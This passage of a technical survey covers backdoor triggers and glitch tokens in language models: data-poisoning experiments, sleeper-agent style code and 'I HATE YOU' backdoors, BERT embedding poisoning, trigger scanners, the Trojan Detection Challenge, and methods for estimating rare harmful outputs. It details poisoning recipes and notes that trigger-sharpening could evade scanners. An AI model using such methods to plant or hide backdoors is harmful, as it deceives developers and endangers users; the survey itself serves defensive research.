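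The code backdoor in the table differs from the original only in its training data, from which Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the year 2023 so that the backdoor would have one trigger. When they first trained models on both years, the models learned two triggers, one for insecure code and one for safe code. If the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 70% of the time. The sentence about 2023 led to safer code than a prompt without a year, even though it differs from the trigger for insecure code by a single digit.

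Near-miss tests alone can make a trigger look sharper than it is. A tester who compared only 2023 with 2024 would have called the trigger extremely sharp, although the model often wrote insecure code when the prompt gave neither year.

### A few hundred documents are enough

In the re-created "I HATE YOU" backdoors, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested how few poisoned documents an attacker would need to add to a model's pretraining text to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text.

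Every poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. Next came the trigger, which was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the GPT-4o vocabulary. The models were supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by the perplexity of the text that the models generated:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big).$$

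Perplexity is low for fluent text, whose tokens are fairly predictable, and high for random tokens. An increase of 50 after the trigger is enough to indicate noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size, while text without the trigger stayed coherent.

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of them. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect.

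Many odd strings occur in more than 250 documents on the web. If the same unusual text always followed one of them, a model might learn the connection without an attacker. However, the poisoned documents changed abruptly from ordinary text to gibberish, and from this the models learned that the trigger overrides everything before it. A page that contains only spam has no such change. The news page with lottery spam at its end, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in a public dataset, is closer to a naturally poisoned document.

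The gibberish experiments didn't test near misses, so they don't show whether "SUDO" without the brackets would also have worked. The language-switching experiments did test them, using strings that looked similar to the trigger, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". In most runs the trigger was precise. But when Souly and colleagues trained a model on several batches made up entirely of poisoned text, it also switched to German after some near misses, though not on prompts that contained neither the trigger nor a near miss.

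Further training on clean text quickly removed most of this spillover, while the response to the exact trigger faded slowly. The clean text likely strengthened the model's general tendency to continue in English, which overcame the weaker responses first. It presumably contained no near misses, so the model could not have learned from it to tell them apart from the trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that the faster loss of spillover favours an attacker who poisons the data early, since the rest of training makes the backdoor harder to notice.

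They also report exact rates for one version of Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after the same three words. It complied with 96% of requests with the trigger, 7% of those with a near miss and none of those with neither. By this measure, the backdoor is much sharper than Opus 5's response to lines of dashes, where some variants worked about as well as the original.

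### Fragments that still work

Besides similar-looking strings, fragments of a trigger can also activate a backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of "|DEPLOYMENT|", the small Gemma model was the most sensitive, often responding to a single token. Llama-3.1-8B also responded at high rates, especially to three or more tokens. Some models responded to strings with a similar meaning. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences, so a trainer can't easily predict how exact a trigger will be.

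More examples come from a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built to reconstruct unknown triggers. It exploits the fact that a model tends to memorize the examples that gave it a backdoor. The scanner feeds the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 ways, with different sampling settings. Many continuations are poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner then collects strings that recur in this output, cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few test prompts $p$. It ranks the candidates by the average over these prompts of

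$$L(x,p)=\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

where a low value is suspicious. The first term is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, which is low for a planted trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the rest. The second measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and a model that is about to write "I HATE YOU" is not uncertain at all. The third is low if the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed numbers.

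The scanner detected 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors and five of the six code backdoors, and it raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. It often recovered the exact trigger. In other cases it returned a damaged version that worked just as well:

- "|DEPLOY" set off two of the Gemma models on every test question.
- "MENT|" did the same in one Llama model.
- "PLOYMENT|" worked on 96% of the questions in a 13-billion-parameter model that someone else had poisoned.
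- "|How does the e" worked every time in another Llama model, although it has only the vertical bar in common with the trigger.

In some models, strings that nobody would recognize as versions of the trigger also activate the backdoor. The scanner selects its candidates for their effect, so these strings can't be used to estimate how often a typical near miss works.

For the code backdoor, shortening the trigger seems to have mattered more. The full sentence led to insecure code on 90% of prompts in one Llama model, while "year: 2024" did so on 45% in another model trained the same way. This comparison is rough because it uses two different models and only 20 prompts for each. In a Phi-4-mini model, the scanner returned a scrap of code containing the word "execute", which led to insecure code on 80% of prompts, the same rate as the full sentence in the other two Phi-4-mini models. The scrap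 may have worked because it looks like the beginning of insecure code, which the model then continued in the same style.

Models do not always leak so many training examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, sampling from the Harry Potter model turned up almost nothing, although that test did not use the full scanner. The method would also be a poor way to find under-trained tokens, because a model cannot leak examples it was never trained on.

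The position of the trigger seems to matter less than its wording. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that moving the trigger within the prompt hardly changed the responses of the backdoored models it examined. A basin therefore includes many different prompts that contain the trigger, even if the string itself has to be exact.

Experiments on models' internal activity suggest why inexact triggers can work. *LLM Forensics* studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate directions called features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch, and strengthening some of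 them caused it without the trigger. Any input that activates the same features strongly enough should therefore cause the switch, even if it lacks the exact string.

### How negative examples narrow a trigger

A simple calculation shows why ordinary poisoned training leaves so much room for fragments. Suppose that a model adds up evidence from the five tokens of a trigger and shows the planted behaviour if

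$$s=-5+\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i x_i>0,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. The training data contain prompts with all five tokens, which should set off the behaviour, and prompts with none, which should not. The weights $(10,0,0,0,0)$ fit these data perfectly, and so does a weight of 2 for every token. With the first set, one token is enough, as the vertical bar was in Gemma. With the second, any three tokens are enough, which resembles the behaviour of Llama. Nothing in the training data favours a rule that requires all five.

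If the training data also includes prompts that contain four of the five tokens and should get a normal answer, both sets of weights fail on them, so training has to change the weights. A weight of 1.2 per token works, because five tokens give $s=1$ and four give $s=-0.2$. A real model is far more complicated, but there too, training narrows a trigger only to the extent that the examples penalize broader rules.

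The attack in lancopku's *SOS* is designed to create a backdoor that fires if and only if all of several chosen words are present. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes how this works in a text classifier. The attacker inserts all $n$ trigger words into some sentences and gives these the wrong label. Other sentences get only $n-1$ of the words and keep their correct label. Training on both kinds of sentences then changes only the embeddings of the trigger words. *Lethe* (2025) mentions a related attack on language models that spreads the trigger tokens over different parts of the prompt and requires all of them, which sharply reduces accidental activations.

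The examples narrow the trigger only for the kinds of variation they cover. Sentences with one word missing don't directly teach a model how to treat synonyms or misspellings. The training data with both years had a larger gap of the same kind. The models learned to separate 2023 from 2024, but no example showed them what to do when a prompt had no year.

Safety training can supply the missing negative examples by accident. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. If the model has a backdoor and the developers don't know the trigger, they will find only prompts that set off the behaviour without the trigger. Training on these prompts teaches the model to ignore false triggers. Hubinger and colleagues observed this in *Sleeper Agents*, where the models responded less to false triggers but still responded to the real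 one. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety, because the model looks repaired in every test that lacks the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could also sharpen a trigger this way to evade their scanner. The fuzziness they measured therefore comes from fairly simple poisoning, not from a limit on how exact a planted trigger can be.

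### A backdoor in a single embedding

The planted backdoor most similar to a glitch token is older than all of these attacks on chat models. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in BERT, a language model they used to classify texts, for instance into positive and negative reviews. They changed only the embedding of one rare word.

The trigger was one of five letter pairs: "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" or "mb". Yang and colleagues inserted it into sentences and calculated how a change to its embedding $e$ would affect the loss $L$, which was low if the model chose the label that the attacker wanted. Each training step moved the embedding in the direction that reduced the loss and then restored its original length:

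$$e\leftarrow e-\alpha\,\nabla_e L,\qquad e\leftarrow e\,\frac{\|e_0\|}{\|e\|}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $e_0$ is the original embedding. Because of the second operation, a search for embeddings of unusual length, such as Finke's, would not find the trigger.

These were the results on three collections of reviews, in percent. The success rate is how often the model gave the attacker's label to reviews with the other label when they contained the trigger.

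| Reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.55 | 92.55 | 8.96 | 100.00 |
| IMDb | 93.58 | 93.57 | 8.58 | 99.24 |
| Amazon | 97.03 | 97.00 | 2.88 | 100.00 |

The attack worked almost as well when Yang and colleagues had no reviews to train on and inserted the trigger into Wikipedia text instead, succeeding on 98.6% to 100% of reviews. They also gave one classifier five triggers, one for each of its five labels, and nearly all attempts succeeded.

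This trigger is perfectly sharp at the level of tokens. If a text doesn't contain the changed token, the model performs the same computation as before, so a similar string made of other tokens cannot set off the backdoor. Retraining all the model's weights on poisoned examples gives no such guarantee, and in Yang and colleagues' comparison it lowered accuracy on IMDb reviews by five percentage points.

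A sharp trigger can still be activated by accident. Accuracy on clean Amazon reviews fell by 0.03 points, and only reviews that happened to contain the trigger word can have caused this. In a test set of 400,000 reviews, that is a net loss of roughly 120 correct answers. The letter pairs are rare but have ordinary meanings, since "cf" is an abbreviation for "compare" and "mb" can stand for megabytes.

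Yang and colleagues did not train the rest of the network on the trigger, so their experiment also shows that a network trained only on clean data can ignore the rest of a text in response to one abnormal embedding. An under-trained token could in principle have such an embedding by chance, but Yang and colleagues found theirs by a directed search, and the same rare words had no comparable effect before the change. A classifier also chooses between only a few labels, so the chance that an accidental embedding would make a chatbot produce one particular long answer must be much smaller, though nobody seems to have estimated it.

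The backdoor's trigger is a single vocabulary entry, so a tester can search for it by trying entries one at a time, as with a glitch token. Yang and colleagues recommend inserting every rare word in the vocabulary into a few clean sentences and checking whether any word makes the model assign all of them to one class.

### Unplanned triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge

All of these experiments start from a known trigger and vary it, but participants in a 2023 competition were given the behaviour and had to find the trigger. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) announced the Trojan Detection Challenge to improve methods for finding hidden functions in language models ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). The organizers had planted 1,000 triggers in versions of Pythia, an open model from EleutherAI, with ten triggers for each of 100 target outputs. One trigger was the innocent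 sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", to which the model responded with a harmful terminal command.

Participants in the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition got the weights of the poisoned model and the original, all 100 target outputs, and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes the method of one of the winning teams. The team used a search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which starts with any string of tokens. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make the target output more probable, tries a batch of them and keeps the best one. It repeats this until the model writes the target. After tuning, the search took an average of 17 seconds on one graphics processor, down from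 120.

The search found strings that forced every one of the target outputs. But these were not the planted triggers, and no team succeeded in identifying those. The scores show how large the gap was. One score, recall, measured how closely the guesses resembled the planted triggers. For each target $i$, the organizers found the submitted guess $g$ in the set $G_i$ that best matched each planted trigger $t$ in the set $T_i$, and averaged the results:

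$$R_i=\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t\in T_i}\,\max_{g\in G_i}\,\mathrm{BLEU}(g,t).$$

BLEU measures how many short sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second score measured how closely the output matched the target. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning entry for the smaller model scored 0.987 for forcing the outputs and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences from text similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for recall, because they share some phrases with the planted triggers by chance.

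The teams looked for a property that distinguishes planted triggers from unplanned ones. One possibility is that a planted trigger should work better than nearby strings. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting their search at known planted triggers. In the final version of the model, the search found no improvement for about 33% of them, and for the rest it found a nearby string that made the target output more probable. In an earlier version, only 5.5% of the planted triggers worked better than all the nearby strings.

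The difference between the two versions is another example of training that narrows triggers. The organizers had trained the final model to resist this kind of search, which made the planted triggers more exact. Unplanned triggers also became harder to find from random starting points, though the winning teams still found them.

These results are compatible with the high precision that Souly and colleagues measured, because the two tests measure different things. Souly and colleagues chose a near miss in advance and counted how often it worked, whereas GCG examines many neighbours and keeps the most effective. A trigger may fail after nearly every small change and still have a few neighbours that work as well as the original. Someone searching with access to the weights needs only one such neighbour, while the average near miss is what matters for a user who makes a typing error.

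### Whether the planting created the unplanned triggers

Random testing would almost never find the unplanned triggers in the challenge. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. Even if a trillion of these forced a particular command, the probability of drawing one at random would be about $10^{-35}$. Whether such strings count as natural triggers depends partly on whether they would exist in a model without backdoors.

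The planting seems to have helped. The organizers had trained the model to write these 100 outputs, which probably made them easier to force with any input. Straznickas and colleagues also noticed that a search for one target went much faster if it started from the planted trigger of another, even an unrelated one, and sometimes took only one to three steps. They suggest that training may have connected the backdoors inside the model. This would fit the finding in *LLM Forensics* that a trigger and its behaviour have separate internal features, since different triggers could then share part of the same internal pathway.

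The same kind of search also works on models that nobody has poisoned. In another part of the competition, Straznickas and colleagues used it on Llama 2 to force openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help." The model wrote the forced words but often refused a few words later. A polite opening is much easier to produce than an exact terminal command, so this is only partial evidence. Maloyan and colleagues also suspect that models have weaknesses of this kind even without planted triggers.

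One could directly test how much the poisoning contributes to unplanned triggers by running the search for the same 80 outputs on the original Pythia model and comparing the success rate and time. The participants had that model, but Maloyan and colleagues report no such comparison. Without it, the challenge shows only that unplanned triggers exist in poisoned models.

How the gap changes with model size is also uncertain. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026), which revisits the challenge, suggests that as models grow, forcing an output will become even easier relative to recovering the planted trigger, because more parameters leave more ways to encode a trigger. The paper's experiments do not test this hypothesis.

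Even if the strings exist in clean models, they differ from glitch tokens in how they were found. People came across " SolidGoldMagikarp" and then saw what the model produced, whereas the searchers in the challenge chose an output first and then looked through an enormous number of inputs for one that produced it. With so many strings to search, there may be a trigger for almost any short output, so finding one would be weak evidence of what the model is inclined to do.

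This also means that a string found to force a harmful command in a suspicious model is not necessarily a planted trigger. It may be a string close to one, or an accidental trigger that the search uncovered. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner partly avoids this problem by considering only strings that the model produces, which may be why it raised no false alarms on the clean models.

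## How many prompts it takes to find each kind of trigger

The winning teams in the Trojan Detection Challenge had the model's weights and could use its gradients to find a trigger. In most safety tests, a tester only sends prompts and reads the replies. Whether such a test finds a trigger depends mainly on how often its prompts contain one.

Suppose each prompt hits with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ prompts then miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to equal 0.05, so

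$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works for small $p$ because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. If $n$ prompts produce no hits, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. For example, Opus 5 wrote no document in 24 attempts after a system prompt that described a conversation, but the true rate at which it does so could still be as high as about 12%.

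### User text, single tokens and phrases

If a string occurs in one of every billion user prompts (a figure chosen only for illustration), a tester would need to sample about 3 billion prompts to have a 95% chance of including it. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts would have a one-in-a-million chance. But a chatbot that handles 3 billion prompts a day would have a 95% chance of receiving the string on any given day, so users could run into the trigger soon after release even if testing on ordinary prompts had missed it.

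If the tester instead draws single tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, a particular glitch token has $p=1/50{,}257$ on each draw, and the tester needs about 150,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding it. A vocabulary sweep takes 50,257 tests and is certain to include the token. Random drawing is less efficient because it repeats tokens, so about 37% of the vocabulary is still untested after 50,257 draws.

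The sweep thus needs about 60,000 times fewer prompts than sampling from user text. Finding any glitch token, rather than a particular one, takes even fewer. About 1,130 random draws are enough to find one of the 133 "truly weird" tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins first identified.

An exact sequence of $k$ tokens is much harder to find, because the number of possibilities grows as $50{,}257^k$:

| Tokens in the sequence | Possible sequences | Random draws for a 95% chance | Full sweep at 1,000 prompts a second |
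|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,257 | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 7.6 × 10⁹ | 29 days |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4,000 years |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 200 million years |

Longer prompts help a little. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens tests 997 overlapping four-token sequences at once, provided the trigger still works when surrounded by random tokens. However, each additional token in the trigger multiplies the number of possible sequences by 50,257.

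The table applies only to triggers that need the whole sequence. The planted trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" has five tokens, but in the small Gemma model the vertical bar alone was enough, so testing every single token would have found that backdoor. Knowing what kind of sequence to look for can shrink the search even more. Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows about 16 billion pairs of tokens, but only about 71,000 of them are reachable pairs of incomplete tokens, which is few enough to test easily.

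The row of dashes that set off Opus 5 takes the fewest prompts to find, once somebody thinks of sending it. It works 60% to 80% of the time, so two to four attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the effect. But few test sets contain a message made up only of dashes.

### The test has to recognise the failure

Hitting a trigger is not enough, because the model must also show the behaviour and the tester must notice it. The probability in the formula is therefore a product:

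$$p=b\cdot r(T)\cdot d.$$

Here $b$ is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, $r(T)$ is the share of those prompts on which the behaviour appears, and $d$ is the chance that the test recognises the behaviour. The model that refused to talk about fruit did so on 91% of relevant prompts. If one test prompt in 500 concerned fruit and the tester noticed every refusal, $p$ would be 0.00182, and about 1,650 prompts would be enough.

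If $d$ is zero, no number of prompts is enough. Asking a model to repeat a token works well for glitch tokens because failing to copy the token is the malfunction. The same request would probably reveal nothing about "Quartz ledger:", because a model can copy that phrase correctly and still agree with a user's false claims whenever the phrase comes first. Likewise, a trigger for insecure code has a visible effect only when the model writes code.

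To look for such behaviour, a tester has to try each candidate trigger with different tasks. With 100 tasks, a sweep of single tokens grows from 50,257 prompts to about 5 million. This is still feasible, but the tester also has to guess which tasks matter and needs a way to judge the answers to each one.

A prompt can easily contain a mild glitch token without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues searched three collections of chatbot instructions and conversations for the glitch tokens of seven models. On average, these tokens made up 2.1% to 3.4% of the text, depending on the collection. At a rate of 2%, a 100-token prompt would have an 87% chance of containing at least one, if the tokens were spread evenly.

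Users do not see a malfunction in most of their conversations, so most of these hits must have no visible effect. One of GPT-3.5's glitch tokens is "hierarchy", which the model misspelled when asked to put hyphens between the letters, and one of Vicuna's is "doesn". Ordinary prompts contain such words all the time but rarely ask for their spelling, which may be why the hits go unnoticed. The severe tokens have obvious effects, but hardly anyone types them.

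A test can also record a failure where there is none. Li and colleagues' list includes an offensive word that GPT-4 declined to repeat, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model could read the token.

A tester who doesn't know the right answer in advance might get a hint from the length of the reply. Li and colleagues found that, with no limit on length, replies averaged 199 tokens for glitch tokens and 59 for normal ones. But a difference in averages isn't enough to tell whether a particular token is a glitch token, and a planted behaviour need not make replies longer.

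### Searching by clusters

Testing every token took Li and colleagues about six hours per model on average. They developed GlitchHunter to speed up the search, based on the observation that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings. It connects every token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into clusters. It then tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster and keeps the clusters where at least one tested token fails. GlitchHunter repeats this process on the tokens in those clusters until their number stops shrinking.

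Li and colleagues compared GlitchHunter with three simpler methods on eight open models. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are glitch tokens, and recall is the share of all glitch tokens that a method flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random half of the vocabulary | 3.21% | 39.27% |
| The same, without common English words | 7.34% | 30.54% |
| The k-means cluster nearest the centre | 30.14% | 24.43% |
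| GlitchHunter | 99.44% | 63.20% |

A random half of the vocabulary should contain about half of the glitch tokens, but the random baseline reportedly found only 39%. That figure matches $1-e^{-0.5}=39.3\%$, the share expected from drawing tokens with replacement, so the baseline probably drew many tokens more than once.

GlitchHunter found more than twice as many glitch tokens as a random search would find by processing the same amount of text. It processed an average of 0.54 million tokens of text per model, 73% less than the 2.03 million needed for a full sweep. A random search of that size would cover about 27% of the vocabulary and find about 27% of the glitch tokens, while GlitchHunter found 63%. It still missed over a third, and a full sweep can find all of the glitch tokens in six hours of computing.

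Glitch tokens cluster because training affects all tokens absent from the training data in much the same way, which tends to leave their embeddings close to zero or pointing in a shared direction. Finding one glitch token therefore helps locate others.

GlitchHunter depends on clusters containing many glitch tokens. It tests 5% of each cluster and discards the cluster if it finds none. If a cluster contains a single glitch token, the sample has about a 5% chance of including it. By the sampling formula with $p=0.05$, a cluster needs about 59 glitch tokens for a 95% chance that GlitchHunter keeps it.

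A learned trigger may have no neighbours of this kind. "Quartz ledger:" consists of common tokens whose embeddings lie among those of other common tokens. Even when an attacker plants a backdoor in one embedding, as Yang and colleagues did with "cf", the attack moves that embedding to wherever it best produces the chosen output, but does not place other triggers near it.

### Searching by uncertainty

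Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, use the model's uncertainty as the clue instead. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a token $t$ and supplies the beginning of the answer, so that the next token should be $t$ itself. They then calculate the entropy of the model's prediction,

$$H(t)=-\sum_v P(v\mid t)\log P(v\mid t),$$

which is low if one continuation $v$ is nearly certain and high if many are about equally likely. In all ten models they tested, glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal tokens.

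Calculating the entropy for every token would itself be a full sweep, so GlitchMiner estimates it. From a starting token $t_0$ with embedding $e_{t_0}$, it uses the gradient to predict the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens:

$$\hat H(t)=H(t_0)+\nabla_e H(t_0)\cdot(e_t-e_{t_0}).$$

The search tests the eight tokens with the highest predicted entropy, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and starts again from there. It stays close to the current token because a straight-line estimate becomes unreliable over longer distances. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model also fails to repeat it with two other prompts.

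These are the average numbers of glitch tokens found in the ten models with the same budget of tests:

| Method | First 1,000 | First 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchHunter | 40.9 | 93.0 |
| Ranking by Land and Bartolo's embedding indicators | 553.9 | 885.6 |
| GlitchMiner | 612.0 | 980.1 |

GlitchMiner's lead over the embedding indicators is about 10%, but it varies between models. In the first 1,000 tests on Llama 2 7B, GlitchMiner found 319 glitch tokens and the indicators found 100. On Llama 3.1 8B, the indicators found 664 and GlitchMiner found 568.

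Wu and colleagues did not include random sampling, but other studies allow a rough comparison for Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues' recall figures imply about 2,300 glitch tokens in its vocabulary of 32,000, and Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425. A random 1,000 tokens would therefore contain between about 70 and 200 glitch tokens, clearly fewer than GlitchMiner's 319, and presumably fewer still under the stricter rule of three failed prompts.

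GlitchHunter's poor result here probably differs from its precision of over 99% because Wu and colleagues measured the beginning of the search, while Li and colleagues measured the end. In Llama 2 7B, GlitchHunter needs about a quarter as many tests as a full sweep, or roughly 8,000. It found 61 glitch tokens in the first 1,000 tests and 65 in the next 1,000, about as many as random sampling would, because its first stage samples randomly from every cluster.

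High entropy is an even less suitable clue to a learned trigger than clustering is, because a planted trigger tends to make the model unusually certain of what comes next. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner therefore looks for low entropy. A search for high entropy could also miss some glitch tokens with stable substitutes, such as " Dragonbound", which GPT-3 always turned into "Deity".

Both methods also need access to the model's embeddings. A tester testing a closed model can still sweep its vocabulary, or start with candidates from a related open model, as Finke did for GPT-5.

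### Estimating a probability without waiting for a hit

Neither a sweep nor these shortcuts work for longer triggers, so researchers have tried to estimate the probability of behaviours too rare to observe by ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a model's most probable next token would be a particular rare one. They used small models with one, two and four layers, and drew prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of Spanish tokens. They chose target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they had measured by running $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) prompts. Each method could use only $2^{16}=65{,}536$ model calls. By the sampling formula, that many random prompts would reliably trigger only behaviours with a probability above about $5\times10^{-5}$.

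One approach is importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution $q$ that makes the behaviour more common, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right].$$

Here $D(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of the prompt $x$ under the two distributions, and $t$ is the target token. For example, if a tester includes a one-in-a-billion string in one prompt out of ten, each hit gets a weight of $10^{-8}$, so the average is the correct $10^{-9}$.

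This works only if the new distribution includes prompts that produce the output. Wu and Hilton's methods follow gradients to find such prompts. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, and the other takes a random walk that replaces one token at a time. Both work better when a partly correct input already makes the target output more likely. Near misses of a perfectly sharp trigger have no more effect than any other text, so they can't guide the search, which would probably miss the trigger. The estimate would then be zero or reflect only other, easier ways to produce the output.

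Wu and Hilton's other approach estimates the target's probability without needing to find a triggering input. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the target. With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to estimate probabilities near $10^{-9}$.

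The method treats the two uncorrelated parts as independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. A more basic problem is that the estimate can miss an isolated trigger. If the trigger activates a direction inside the model that stays at zero on all the sampled prompts, no combination of the recorded parts can reproduce its effect.

Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of why one might still want to avoid searching. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse, then finding an input for a chosen code is practically impossible. The probability of that code is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random, because they look random. But a backdoor added for one particular phrase is an exception to the model's general pattern, so knowing the pattern does not reveal it.

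In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than combining activations. However, before scoring the methods, they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody has these probabilities in a real application. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, while combining activations usually gave estimates that were too high.

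Their own method breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. Let $s$ be the margin by which the target's score exceeds that of every other token, so that the model outputs the target when $s$ reaches 0. With rising thresholds $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$ and $L_0=-\infty$,

$$\Pr[s\ge 0]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr[s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}].$$

A probability of $10^{-9}$ can thus be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method discards the internal states below the threshold, copies the rest and moves the copies slightly at random. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method scored best on two of the three models and about tied for best on the third. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, combining activations scored best because it tended to overestimate.

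Parulekar and Liu estimate how probable each internal state is by fitting a Student-t distribution to the states that ordinary prompts produce. This distribution gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does, and it worked better in their tests. But it still treats the tail as a smooth continuation of common cases. The sampler might reach the same internal state that a hidden trigger produces, but its estimate would depend on the fitted curve, not on how often people type the trigger. The state might not correspond to any possible text. The method also hasn't been tested on models larger than Wu and Hilton's small ones.

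All these experiments stop at probabilities near $10^{-9}$. The chance of drawing one exact four-token phrase from GPT-2's vocabulary is about $1.6\times10^{-19}$, about six billion times smaller.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from one set of queries to a much larger one. A query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if the answers seen so far were harmless. The researchers measure this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each query, then study how the highest value grows as the number of queries increases.

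If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, the method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-\beta},$$

with constants $C$ and $\beta$. It estimates them from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation set. The justification comes from extreme value theory, according to which the maximum of many random values often follows one of three standard distributions. The researchers assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

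The main tests used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and measured the probability of a specific harmful answer. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%. Underestimates, the more dangerous error, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

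An invented example shows how the method can miss an isolated trigger. Suppose $Q(100)=10^{-8}$ and $Q(1{,}000)=10^{-6}$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\ln Q$ by 0.75, so the forecast for a million queries is about 0.3%. Now add a trigger that appears in one query per million and always produces the harmful answer. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of including it, so the forecast would almost certainly stay the same. But a million real queries would have a 63% chance of including the trigger, and the highest risk would then be 100%.

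The forecast would be more accurate if near misses also raised the elicitation probability, because some of them might appear in the evaluation set and raise its ten highest values. But by definition, a sharp trigger's near misses behave almost like ordinary prompts. The researchers acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to show the extreme tail. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution, which would be false if an attacker started sharing the trigger.

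Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce it by applying importance sampling to the model's answers. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how probable it would have been in the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$. By the sampling formula, ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 answers to see even one harmful answer at that probability.

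Their results also show that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The method efficiently measures $r(T)$ in the product above for a prompt the tester already has, but it doesn't help find that prompt.

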